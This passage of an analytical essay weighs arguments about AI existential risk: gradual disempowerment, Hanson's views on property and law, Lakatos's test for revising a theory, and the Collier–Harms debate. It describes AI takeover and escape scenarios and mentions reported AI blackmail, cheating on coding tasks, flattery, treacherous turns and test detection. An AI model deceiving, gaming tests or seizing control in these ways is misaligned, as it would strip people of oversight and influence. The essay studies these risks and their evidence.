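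He adds that people respond to what they expect as well as to what happens. If customers believe a bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it does fail. Similarly, people who expect AI to make them powerless might act while they still have power. Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for a social break caused by the expectation of very advanced AI.

He is right that it is hard to believe people would slide into irrelevance without serious opposition. But opposition can speed a technology up as well as slow it down. The success of the atom bomb, one of his own examples, persuaded governments to spend far more on military science. A country afraid of losing its independence to foreign AI might build its own AI faster.

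Opposition also needs leverage. British coal miners won a large pay rise in 1972 and helped bring down a government in 1974, because power stations couldn't run without their coal. When they struck again in 1984, the government had stockpiled coal and could burn more oil. There were no power cuts, and the miners lost after a year. The theory of gradual disempowerment predicts that nearly everyone will lose their leverage in this way. If it is correct, people have the most power to resist early on, when they have the least reason to. They would have to act on a forecast, so Jedlička's point about expectations matters a great deal.

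Another dispute is about whether better engineering would solve the problem. Mowshowitz, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, treats gradual disempowerment as the default even if every AI faithfully serves its user and developer, and he thinks humans would be unlikely to survive it for long. In the LessWrong discussion of his essay, a commenter objected that this is exactly the sort of problem that corrigible AI addresses. (A corrigible AI lets people correct it or shut it down.)

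The objection is strongest against the claim that the loss is irreversible. If all the machines would stop when told to, humanity could in principle change its mind decades later. But a company that stops its machines while its rivals keep theirs running goes bankrupt, so the order would have to come from a government, or from most of the owners acting together. If only a few owners could give that order, most people would still have lost their influence, though to other people rather than to machines.

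A LessWrong reader of *Gradual Disempowerment* wanted more concrete scenarios and more evidence for its empirical claims. This is a fair complaint. Rentier states show what can happen when a government doesn't need its citizens' taxes, but no government has yet been able to do without their labour, obedience and willingness to fight as well.

### Horses and pensioners

The economic part of this argument is older than the paper. Bostrom compares human workers to horses in the chapter of *Superintelligence* on multipolar outcomes. Carriages and ploughs made horses more useful, and then cars and tractors replaced them. The United States had about 26 million horses in 1915 and 2 million by the early 1950s. Shapira also used horses to explain why the whole world need not grow together, in the commentary he added after debating Hanson, in *Robin Hanson AI X-Risk Debate Highlights and Analysis*.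 He said that horses stopped growing with the human economy when it stopped using them.

Unlike horses, people own land, buildings and shares. Bostrom noted that capital already earned about 30 percent of the world's income. If machines did all the work, capital would earn nearly all of that income, and people who owned even a little capital could become very rich. But he warned that competition could favour minds with no inner life, leaving a world of technological marvels with nobody to enjoy them, which he called "a Disneyland without children". He also thought a multipolar world might not last, because an economy of ems could later invent a better kind of AI, and that second transition could produce a single winner.

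Hanson has long expected a future much like the one described in the hopeful half of this chapter. By Shapira's account, Hanson's main scenario is a sudden change in which the world economy starts doubling every two months. Ems or AIs would do the work. Because they are so easy to copy, their wages would stay close to the cost of running them. No human could live on such a wage, so people would live on their investments.

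Those investments wouldn't have to be large. An economy that doubles every two months grows 4,096-fold in two years. If people then owned 1 percent of it, their share would be worth about 41 times everything the world produces today. This helps explain why Hanson can forecast the end of human labour without calling it a disaster.

In *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (2023), an essay for Quillette, Hanson divides the future population into AIs, people who own AIs or what AIs need, and everyone else. He says almost everyone today is in the third group. If AI suddenly took most jobs, most people would lose their ability to earn a living, and without enough charity "most humans might starve". He suggests insurance that pays out only if this happens, from a worldwide portfolio of the assets that would gain value. This would protect people in countries with no AI industry to tax. But they, or some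 benefactor, would have to buy it in advance, and somebody would have to make the owners of those assets pay after the policyholders had lost their economic importance.

Hanson and the theorists of gradual disempowerment both expect human labour to lose its value while many AIs compete and no single system rules. They disagree about whether people would survive this and keep their property, and about whether the outcome would be bad if they did.

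### Whether people would keep their property

Hanson is calm mainly because he thinks law can protect humans. In *Prefer Law to Values*, a 2009 post, he compares living among far more capable robots to choosing a country to retire in. Retirees have few skills to sell, so they care less about what their neighbours value than about whether those neighbours respect their property. He writes that if the robots keep the peace with us under the same law they use among themselves, our "retirement income" should buy us a comfortable if not central place in their world.

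Hanson also responds to the worry that robots would simply take everything. Working adults today could rob and kill retired people, who no longer produce anything, but they don't. Hanson thinks they hold back mainly out of fear of punishment and disapproval, more than out of kindness. People who start one such "grabby" revolution also have to fear being victims of the next.

The comparison with retirees leaves out several things that protect them. Workers expect to grow old themselves, many retirees are their parents, and retirees vote. AIs would not expect to become human, but they might expect to become obsolete, which supports Hanson's argument. In an economy that doubles every two months, the best AI of one year is out of date the next, so it has a reason to support laws that protect whoever has fallen behind. This applies only if AIs own property and care what happens to them later,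 rather than being owned and replaced with newer systems.

The condition that everyone lives under the same law is harder to meet. American courts protected the property of settlers on land that the United States had taken from native nations, often by breaking treaties. The settlers had the reliable law they needed among themselves without extending it to everyone. An informer in a conspiracy of AIs might fear being the next victim, but a rule that only humans lose their property clearly exempts every AI.

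Shapira pressed Hanson on this by mentioning his grandfather's family, who were Jews in Poland. Hanson agreed that the law can change suddenly and that anyone planning to stay for decades has to think about that. He said one of the biggest risks is that we set up separate legal, financial and political systems for AIs, which would then have fewer ties to us when they became more powerful, so he wants shared systems. His advice is sensible, but his forecast doesn't guarantee that anyone will follow it. In Critch's Production Web, companies leave human banks and regulators behind because those institutions are too slow, and an economy that doubles every two months would put far more pressure on slow institutions than ours does.

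The English aristocracy is a more encouraging precedent. In 1800 its members owned much of the country's land and dominated Parliament, but they mostly didn't own the industrial economy that then grew up. They lost control of the government, but many kept their estates for a century or more, until taxes and falling rents forced a lot of them to sell. People can evidently keep their property after they stop being useful. But the new rich were the aristocrats' fellow citizens and often married their children. The economy Hanson expects would also grow about as much in a year as an economy growing at today's pace would in a century.

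Hanson's own estimate of how quickly society would change makes the problem worse. In *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future* (2023), he says that hopes of a peaceful retirement are "far from assured" if a decade brings as much cultural change as a thousand years do now. At that rate, a person who retires for thirty years has to keep their property through 3,000 years' worth of change at today's pace. If each year's worth of change brings a 1 in 1,000 chance that humans lose everything, the chance of keeping that property throughout retirement is about 5 percent. With a risk of 1 in 10,000, it is 74 percent. Few governments have lasted long enough to provide evidence of which risk is closer to the true one.

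Even if their property is secure, people may not be able to afford enough land and energy. Suppose human wealth doubles every 2.2 months, slightly more slowly than the economy, because people spend some of their returns. After two years they are about 1,900 times as rich. But if the AIs have bid up the price of land and energy as fast as the economy grew, people can afford a bit less than half as much of them as at the start, and after four years less than a quarter. Manufactured goods would be almost free, but farmland might not be, so people would need to own it outright or persuade the AIs to leave some of it alone.

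Hanson's argument shows that nobody should assume AIs would take everything just because they could. But it depends on the AIs continuing to enforce the claims of people who contribute nothing to production or defence, through a faster upheaval than any legal system has survived.

### Whether new values would be a loss

In *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future*, Hanson also argues that people are wrong to expect the future to share their values. He says that human culture is very flexible, that over the last 100,000 years it has changed about as fast as technology and the economy, and that this pace will probably rise more than fiftyfold within the next century or so. He concludes that our descendants will soon hold values we would find strange, whether they are made of flesh or "metal and math". If they arrive while we are still alive, he argues, we will be in conflict with them and they will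 be stronger.

He then compares this ordinary future with foom. Foom is faster, its minds are artificial, and a single AI is less likely than a whole world to respect the property of obsolete humans. Hanson asks whether the difference in materials can matter so much. He also asks people who trust human descendants more than AIs how sure they are that those descendants wouldn't kill them.

One reader commented under the post that Hanson had hardly mentioned a difference between the two futures that "seems important", the death of all humans. Grandparents may dislike their grandchildren's politics and religion, but they usually don't expect their grandchildren to kill them.

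*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* takes a stronger objection to Hanson's argument from Kulveit and colleagues. Until now, cultures could change only in ways that kept people productive, and therefore alive. That limit ruled out many possible cultures, and it would no longer apply once AI had made human labour obsolete. Past changes in values are therefore a poor guide to future ones, because they all took place in societies that would have collapsed without people. Hanson is right that values have always changed, but he can't infer that people will survive the next change.

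Hanson also criticizes the motives of people who fear AI. In the Quillette essay he accuses them of "othering" it, meaning that they treat it as an outsider to control when they could trade with it. Carlsmith (2024) examines this charge in *Does AI risk "other" the AIs?*, part of a series about how much control over the future anyone should want. He finds some of Hanson's critique unconvincing but thinks it points to something uncomfortable. In Yudkowsky's story, the danger comes from AIs that want to steer the whole future by their own values, and the proposed solution is for humans to steer it by theirs. Most people would object if their great-grandparents had set the values of everyone born since.

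One can accept this and still fear AI. Wanting to stay alive and keep one's house is a much smaller demand than wanting to choose the values of every later generation. Hanson's charge is fair against people who make the larger demand, but most scenarios in this literature end with even the smaller one unmet.

### What Hanson's 1 percent covers

In the Quillette essay, Hanson's estimate of "much less than one percent" refers only to foom, the same scenario that his seven conditions for Shapira describe, though people often quote him as putting the risk of doom from AI below 1 percent. In the 2023 interview *Robin Hanson Says You're Going to Live*, Hanania likewise reports less than 1 percent for a fast takeoff that ends the world.

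These figures don't cover the other dangers Hanson takes seriously. In his Quillette essay, he says that a coalition of AIs and their human allies could seize everything and that most humans might then die. He writes that such revolutions "remain possible, with or without AI", but gives no probability for them.

One forum commenter reported that Hanson had given a much higher number, about a 30 percent chance of human extinction within a year of human-level AI. The commenter was recalling Twitter posts and had no recent link, so the figure is second-hand. An older comment gives 1 percent for an AI built by a very small group that fooms and destroys the world, and between 1 and 50 percent for existential risk from machine intelligence of every kind, including ems. These reports are consistent with each other and with what he has published. A year is also a long time in his forecast, since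 the economy would grow at least 64-fold. But the reports are too thin to establish that he believes the 30 percent figure. The safest conclusion is that he has published a very low estimate for foom and no comparable one for extinction by other routes.

Part of the confusion comes from the word "doom". Christiano (2023), in *My views on "doom"*, separates dying from having a bad future, because he thinks there is a good chance of a bad future in which people survive. He gave a 20 percent chance that most humans die within ten years of AI making human labour obsolete, and a 46 percent chance that humanity has irreversibly messed up its future by then. Either number could be his "probability of doom", depending on what the person asking means.

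The gap is wider with Hanson, because he doesn't consider some of these futures bad. The interview left Hanania more hopeful that his children would live to grow up, but he reports that Hanson expects artificial life to conquer the Earth eventually, probably with values quite unlike ours. Hanson regards ems, and to a lesser degree other AIs, as our descendants. He acknowledges that many critics find it unacceptable for humans to lose their central place "even if AIs earned their better positions fairly", but he doesn't share that view.

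In one hypothetical future, a billion people live comfortably on their investments in 2100 while AIs run every government and company. No human decision has affected the course of events for decades, and the AIs are settling other planets for reasons people can't follow. Hanson could call this a success, since nobody has robbed or killed the humans. Kulveit and colleagues would say that an existential catastrophe had already happened, because they count the permanent loss of human influence as one. Better forecasting could show whether the billion people would still be alive, but it would not settle whether their loss of influence is a catastrophe.

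## Whether the change of argument is a revision or a rescue

In 2008 Yudkowsky expected catastrophe mainly because he thought one AI would outgrow the rest of the world in weeks. Much of the evidence since then counts against that scenario, yet many who feared catastrophe still do. They now describe AIs that defect together, companies that people can't stop, or institutions that no longer need people.

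A critic can reasonably suspect that pessimists decided AI was dangerous first and found the arguments later. If one project had raced ahead, they would have counted that as support. Many projects advanced together instead, and pessimists said this was dangerous too. If fast and slow takeoffs both end in disaster, with one winner or with many, it is unclear what evidence could have persuaded them that AI was safe. The new scenarios also depend on premises that foom did not require, such as cooperation among rival AIs.

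Scientists often change their arguments, and doing so is not a fault in itself. The philosopher Imre Lakatos (1922–1974) worked out a way to tell good changes from bad ones.

### How Lakatos judged repairs to a theory

Karl Popper held that a scientific theory must rule something out, so that an observation could prove it wrong. Lakatos thought this was too strict, because good scientists often keep theories that observation seems to have refuted. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* gives the example of Copernicus, who in 1543 published his theory that the Earth goes round the Sun. The theory implied that nearby stars should appear to shift slightly against distant ones over the year. Astronomers kept the theory even though nobody could see this shift for nearly three centuries. They detected it in 1838, when telescopes were good enough.

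Lakatos therefore judged a whole series of theories, which he called a research programme. Each programme has a hard core of claims that its supporters refuse to give up, and a protective belt of other assumptions that they are willing to change. The core often predicts nothing by itself. An astronomer can't work out where to find Mars from Newton's laws until he adds assumptions about the positions and masses of the planets. If Mars is somewhere else, he changes those assumptions and keeps the laws.

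This is good science only if the programme is progressive, meaning that each new version predicts something new and some of those predictions come true. Lakatos defined a new fact as one that the old theory made improbable or even ruled out (quoted in *Science as Successful Prediction*). In the opposite case, a degenerating programme, "theories are fabricated only in order to accommodate known facts", as he said in a 1973 radio talk excerpted in Today in Science History's *Imre Lakatos Quotations*.

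The French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier made the same kind of repair twice, with opposite results. Uranus strayed from the path that Newton's laws predicted, so he proposed that an unseen planet was pulling on it, and in 1846 observers found Neptune close to where he had predicted. Mercury strayed too, so he proposed another planet, which astronomers named Vulcan. Nobody found it, and in 1915 Einstein explained Mercury's orbit without it. Le Verrier had no way to tell in advance which repair would work, but observers could test both by looking for the planet he proposed.

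### Which claims are the core

Of the six claims in Yudkowsky's case, claim 1 (AI will far exceed human ability) and claim 5 (its goals will not be ours by default) look most like a hard core. These two claims alone don't imply a catastrophe, because people might keep such an AI locked up, or other AIs might hold it in check. Claims 2, 3 and 4 explain how the AI would win, so they belong to the protective belt. The multipolar scenarios replace claims 3 and 4 with human dependence on AI and coordination among AIs.

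A critic could answer that it is easy to call foom part of the protective belt now that it is in doubt. Yudkowsky spent far more effort on foom in 2008 than on any other route to disaster, and a reader at the time could easily have taken it for the core. But it was not his only argument even then, since he also argued that humans would be in danger even if AIs traded all their improvements.

The dates are also some evidence against the charge. Bostrom discussed multipolar outcomes in 2014 and Christiano published his scenario in 2019, before the release of GPT-3 in 2020 and ChatGPT in 2022. Christiano therefore could not have invented his scenario to explain why several companies later had language models of similar ability. But he wrote it long after Hanson had criticised foom, so it may still have been a response to criticism. Critch's Production Web (2021) and the paper on gradual disempowerment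 (2025) came later, but both develop ideas that Bostrom or Christiano had already published.

### Who changed the argument

Adamczewski (2019), in *A shift in arguments for AI risk*, described the change while it was happening. He found that Bostrom's *Superintelligence* depended on a sudden jump in ability at three points. The jump would give one AI a decisive strategic advantage, stop people from solving the problem by trial and error, and make likely a "treacherous turn", in which an AI behaves well until it is strong enough to turn on its makers.

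Christiano and the researcher Katja Grace dropped the assumption of a sudden jump in AI capability but still expected AIs to have the wrong goals. Other writers worried about misuse, war between great powers, or competition that erodes human values. Adamczewski thought most of these newer arguments were less detailed than Bostrom's, and that misuse, war and competition would rarely threaten humanity's whole future. He thought Christiano and Grace seemed to leave open whether the harm they described would count as an existential risk. These weaker claims are evidence against a rescue, since people determined to save a conclusion don't usually weaken it.

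One of his readers explained why the argument could hold without a jump. A decisive strategic advantage depends on the best AI's lead over the second best, whereas the newer argument depends on AIs' lead over people, which can keep growing while the leading AIs stay level with each other. Evidence against locality therefore has little bearing on the newer argument.

The researcher Ben Garfinkel criticised the older arguments in an interview with Lempel, Wiblin and Harris (2020), *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments*. He objected to the "brain in a box" picture, in which one system goes from unimpressive to overwhelming while the rest of the world stays much as it is today. If progress is smooth, people should meet milder versions of the danger first and have a chance to work on them. Garfinkel concluded that the classic arguments gave weaker reasons for alarm than many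 people assumed, but not that AI was safe.

A field's argument can change without anyone in it changing their mind. Suppose ninety researchers who don't expect foom join ten who do. The share who expect it falls from 100 percent to 10, though nobody has conceded anything. Something like this seems to have happened. Another of Adamczewski's readers suggested that people who had always worried about misuse had joined the group.

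A critic who calls the change of argument a rescue therefore has to name somebody who made it. The charge doesn't fit Christiano, who argued against foom in 2018 and has since moved towards a faster takeoff. It doesn't fit Byrnes either, who in *Foom & Doom 1* still expects a sharp, local takeoff. Soares has changed his emphasis, since he no longer gives self-modification a special role.

Yudkowsky is the most important case, and he hasn't abandoned foom. In *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book, he and Soares call very fast self-improvement "decently likely" but say their argument doesn't need it. They seem less sure about locality than Yudkowsky was in 2013, when he leaned towards the local case. The supplement says it is "a hard call" whether one AI will come to dominate. His stated confidence has therefore changed, although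 one of his colleagues at MIRI thinks a single winner is still his default guess.

### Whether the new scenarios predict anything

A long period of useful AI with many small, correctable failures would be unlikely if foom were the normal course of events. Christiano's 2019 story includes such a period, and it has arrived. By Lakatos's standard, this makes the story progressive compared with foom. But people who expect AI to turn out well also predicted this period, so its arrival isn't evidence that it will end badly.

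A better test would be an event that gradualists who are optimistic about AI didn't expect. The unprompted cooperation among OpenAI's escaped agents in 2026 is one candidate, but because the agents all belonged to one company, it is only a small success for the pessimists, much smaller than the discovery of Neptune was for Newtonian mechanics.

The harshest critics doubt that pessimists make testable predictions at all. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) call the approach of Yudkowsky and Soares closer to theology than to science. The three founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all valuable work. They complain that Yudkowsky and Soares foresaw neither language models nor how easily developers would get such capable systems to behave in a friendly way, yet treat every new result as compatible with their theory. Most people who use chatbots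 never see one plan to kill everyone. The critics compare the suspicion that AIs secretly have such plans to the suspicion that a colleague who brings homemade cookies to the office means to poison everyone, which we don't take seriously without specific evidence.

In *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*, S.K. answered the essay point by point. S.K. argued that no present AI could survive without people or take over the world, so none would gain anything by trying. An AI with dangerous goals might therefore behave just as well as a safe one for now. This is a fair reply to the cookies example, but it makes good behaviour almost useless as evidence for either side.

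Pessimists who would have explained away an absence of bad behaviour in AIs can't treat its presence as strong support. In the supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares list six cases, including blackmail in tests, cheating on coding tasks and flattery of users, and say these are just what their theory predicts. Suppose their theory gave such cases a 60 percent chance of appearing, and a more hopeful theory gave them 30 percent. Seeing them would double the odds in favour of the pessimists. But if no such cases had appeared, the odds would have had to fall by about 43 percent, because the two theories gave that outcome chances of 40 and 70 percent.

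Barnett and colleagues have a similar problem. They believe that developers can make AI safe by releasing it, watching for faults and fixing them, as OpenAI did between GPT-1 and GPT-5. If an AI behaves well, they can say the method worked, and if it behaves badly, they can say the next version will be better. To make their claim testable, they would have to say what would show that the method had failed, such as the same fault coming back in each stronger model however often developers remove it.

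Barnett and colleagues also argue that the six cases look human rather than alien, since flattery and even Nazism are things people do. S.K. replied that human drives are not reassuring, because controlling AIs with such drives might be as hard as it would have been to keep Germans from embracing Nazism. A reader of the essay on the Effective Altruism Forum likewise thought that one human who became superintelligent would be dangerous enough. Claim 5 can therefore hold in a weaker form, in which the AI's goals merely differ from ours. But people with different goals can usually live together under law, so the weaker form gives less reason to expect extinction.

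Much of the discussion under that copy was about money. Some readers distrusted the essay because its authors could become very rich from AI, and another answered that MIRI pays Yudkowsky to warn about it. Yudkowsky pointed out that he had already changed MIRI's public mission twice. In 2001 he told its main backer, who was paying for a direct attempt to build AI, that alignment might be a problem. In the early 2020s he announced that technical work on alignment would not be finished in time. He had something to lose each time, and the changes show that he isn't just repeating himself. But both times he became more worried, so we can't learn from them what evidence would reassure him.

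### Whether the case needs a sudden jump

Barnett and his Mechanize co-founders also dispute the "gap between before and after" on which Yudkowsky and Soares base claim 6. In Yudkowsky and Soares's account, an AI before the gap is too weak to kill everyone, while an AI after it would succeed if it tried, so any method of controlling it has to work the first time. The Mechanize founders think there is a long middle ground, in which AIs would be like Microsoft, which would be hard to shut down but couldn't take over the world. They argue that people can find and correct problems while AIs are in that position.

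Clara Collier had made a similar point in her review of the book for Asterisk. She argued that if AI improves continuously, even fairly quickly, people will have more than one chance to get it right. She found it very hard to believe that, without a radical break, doom is certain or every plan to prevent it must fail.

Collier had originally written that everything in the book depended on an intelligence explosion. Max Harms of MIRI disagreed in *Contra Collier on IABIED* (2025), answering that the AI in the book's main story can't improve itself much until it has disempowered humanity. He said Yudkowsky and Soares wrote it this way to show that their argument doesn't need foom. They also mention a version with thousands of superhuman AIs that wait for the right day to act.

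Harms thought people would have only one chance, however fast AI takeoff was. He compared the situation to deflecting an asteroid on course for Earth. Earlier space missions would have taught us a great deal about how to do it, but if the attempt failed, everyone would die. Similarly, we could learn from a weak AI that tried to take over and failed, but this would not give us experience with one strong enough to succeed.

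Replying in the comments, Collier agreed that her wording about foom had been inaccurate, but she still thought the story needed a large break between the dangerous AI and everything before it. The AI, called Sable, thinks overnight and comes up with its first workable plan to escape. Another commenter objected that Sable has the same kinds of abilities and desires as earlier models, only stronger, and that a first successful plan has to come at some point in any continuous story.

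Collier's better argument was about the word "superintelligence". Harms had defined the thing nobody should build as a misaligned superintelligence *capable of taking over the world*. Such an AI could take over by definition, but it doesn't follow that every misaligned superintelligence could. Whether one could depends on its opponents as well as its intelligence. It might outdo all human experts and still fail because a new biological weapon needs months of laboratory work, or because people with AIs of their own resist.

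This allows several attempts, but each one is another opportunity for disaster. Suppose developers build twenty generations of AI, each with a 5 percent chance of taking over. The chance that at least one takes over is 64 percent. If people learn enough from each generation to halve the risk from the next, the total is just under 10 percent. Gradual progress therefore helps only if lessons from one generation still work on the next. Harms likewise wrote that alignment work done on Monday has to remain relevant on Tuesday.

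People may also fail to notice when they have passed their last chance. One commenter argued that the point of no return could come long before an AI takes over, because each year of investment makes AI harder to stop. Claim 6 would then still be true in a gradual takeoff, but nobody could say when that point came.

By the end, Collier and Harms were closer than their essays suggest. Collier granted that MIRI's case might be plausible without a discontinuity but couldn't see why doom would be certain. Harms liked that framing and agreed that the book doesn't prove that doom is certain. They still disagreed about how easily a misaligned superintelligence could take over.

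### How much confidence should fall

Suppose a woman gives foom a 50 percent chance. She puts the chance of doom at 80 percent if foom happens and 5 percent if it doesn't, so her total chance of doom is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.05, or 42.5 percent. Then she studies the evidence on locality and cuts her estimate of foom to 10 percent.

| | Chance of foom | Doom if foom | Doom if no foom | Total chance of doom |
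|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 50% | 80% | 5% | 42.5% |
| Foom becomes less likely | 10% | 80% | 5% | 12.5% |
| She accepts a separate argument for doom without foom | 10% | 80% | 30% | 35% |

If she changes nothing else, her total probability of doom falls by 30 percentage points. An independent argument that raises her probability of doom if there is no foom to 30 percent restores most of those points. She would have to raise it to about 38 percent to return to her original total of 42.5 percent.

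Someone who had believed in the multipolar danger all along should also become less worried. If they had always put the chance of doom without foom at 30 percent, their total chance of doom would have fallen from 55 percent to 35. Anyone who thinks foom is more dangerous than the alternative has to lower their total when foom becomes less likely, unless they also find new reasons to fear the alternative.

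Yudkowsky and Soares avoid this by treating the two cases as about equally dangerous. In the book's supplement they write that AIs only have to keep getting better until they surpass us, and that "it doesn't matter much whether that happens quickly or slowly". If doom is 95 percent likely either way, the chance of foom makes no difference to the total. This is consistent, but as foom becomes less likely, the total depends almost entirely on the probability of doom without foom. The arguments for that probability can't assume a single AI that nobody can resist, or anything else that depends on foom.

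A new scenario is by itself only weak evidence of danger. Clever people looking for a way things could go wrong will often find one, whether or not the danger is real. Suppose they would find a plausible scenario 90 percent of the time if the danger were real and 60 percent of the time if it weren't. Finding one should then raise a 5 percent estimate to only about 7 percent. Raising it to 30 percent would take evidence about eight times as likely if the danger is real as if it isn't.

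Such evidence would have to bear on the new premises, especially whether AIs with different owners would cooperate against people. There is a little already, since the spillover that makes foom less likely can also spread faults between systems. Pessimists may therefore fairly regain some of what they lose on foom. But no evidence so far comes close to being eight times as likely if they are right as if they are wrong.

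### What survives, and what weakens

The evidence for claim 1 has grown stronger since 2008, because AI now makes discoveries that human experts had not managed to make. Claim 5 still holds, though more people dispute it than before. Training on human writing gives AIs many human habits, and developers can correct a lot of bad behaviour, but neither fact shows what a much more capable AI would do if it could safely disobey. Claim 6 may still hold in the form of a point of no return that nobody can see in advance. Claim 2 is unresolved, but the multipolar scenarios don't depend on it.

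The argument that there would be no warning is much weaker. As *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* explains, a sudden foom would require a complete theory of alignment beforehand, without any experiments to test it. In a gradual takeoff, people can make some mistakes and learn from them. But governments and companies all push in different directions, so no one can control events from a single place, though there are many chances to influence them.

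Warnings don't guarantee a good response either. One of Adamczewski's readers imagined decades of worsening AI accidents, each starting a bitter political argument. In this scenario, some countries ban the research, while others speed it up, hoping that smarter systems will help solve the problem. Another reader doubted that developers would fix an AI's goals early, because a slightly misaligned AI could still be useful enough to sell.

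The remedies have to change as well. If one AI is going to take everything, the obvious plan is to make sure a careful team builds it first. In a multipolar world, that team's AI would be one among many, and its good behaviour wouldn't stop the others from depriving people of influence, whether by cooperating or by competing. Rules would have to cover every major developer, and somebody would have to watch how AIs from different companies deal with one another.

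One of MIRI's proposals fits the new picture better than the old one. Yudkowsky and Soares want to make it illegal to own more than eight of the best graphics chips of 2024 without international monitoring. Harms puts the price of eight such chips at over $200,000, so few private individuals would notice the limit. In the world Yudkowsky imagined in 2008, where a desktop computer might be enough for a dangerous AI, inspectors looking for expensive chips would have missed the danger, but they have a much better chance now that advanced AI needs enormous data centres. The case for monitoring chips doesn't depend on foom. Collier thinks the proposal would wreck the world economy, which Harms denies.

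### What would count against the multipolar case

If foom happened in a few weeks, nobody could do much with evidence that arrived along the way. A gradual takeoff should provide years of it, and several observations would make a multipolar catastrophe less likely:

- AIs that monitor other AIs report misconduct reliably, even by copies of themselves, and stronger models do this at least as well as weaker ones.
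- Methods that correct a fault in one generation of AI keep working in later generations, so that developers don't have to start again each time.
- Weaker AIs sometimes try to deceive people and get caught, as one would expect without a sudden jump, but such attempts become rarer in stronger models, and tools that examine what happens inside those models find no hidden ones.
- Companies that require human approval for important decisions grow about as fast as companies that don't.
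- Governments and firms still give way to voters, customers and strikers after AI has taken over a large share of the work.

The first three observations become harder to trust as AI improves. S.K. notes that the best models can probably already detect tests, so an AI waiting for a chance to misbehave could pass the same tests as an honest one. Researchers would have to watch AIs in ordinary use, where they have real opportunities to misbehave, and compare their behavior with what is happening inside them.

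The last two are much harder for an AI to fake, because they concern the growth of whole companies and the results of elections and strikes. They also test the scenarios in which no AI disobeys anyone. If requiring human approval reduced a company's growth by only 1 percent, for example, there would be little of the competitive pressure that drives Critch's Production Web.
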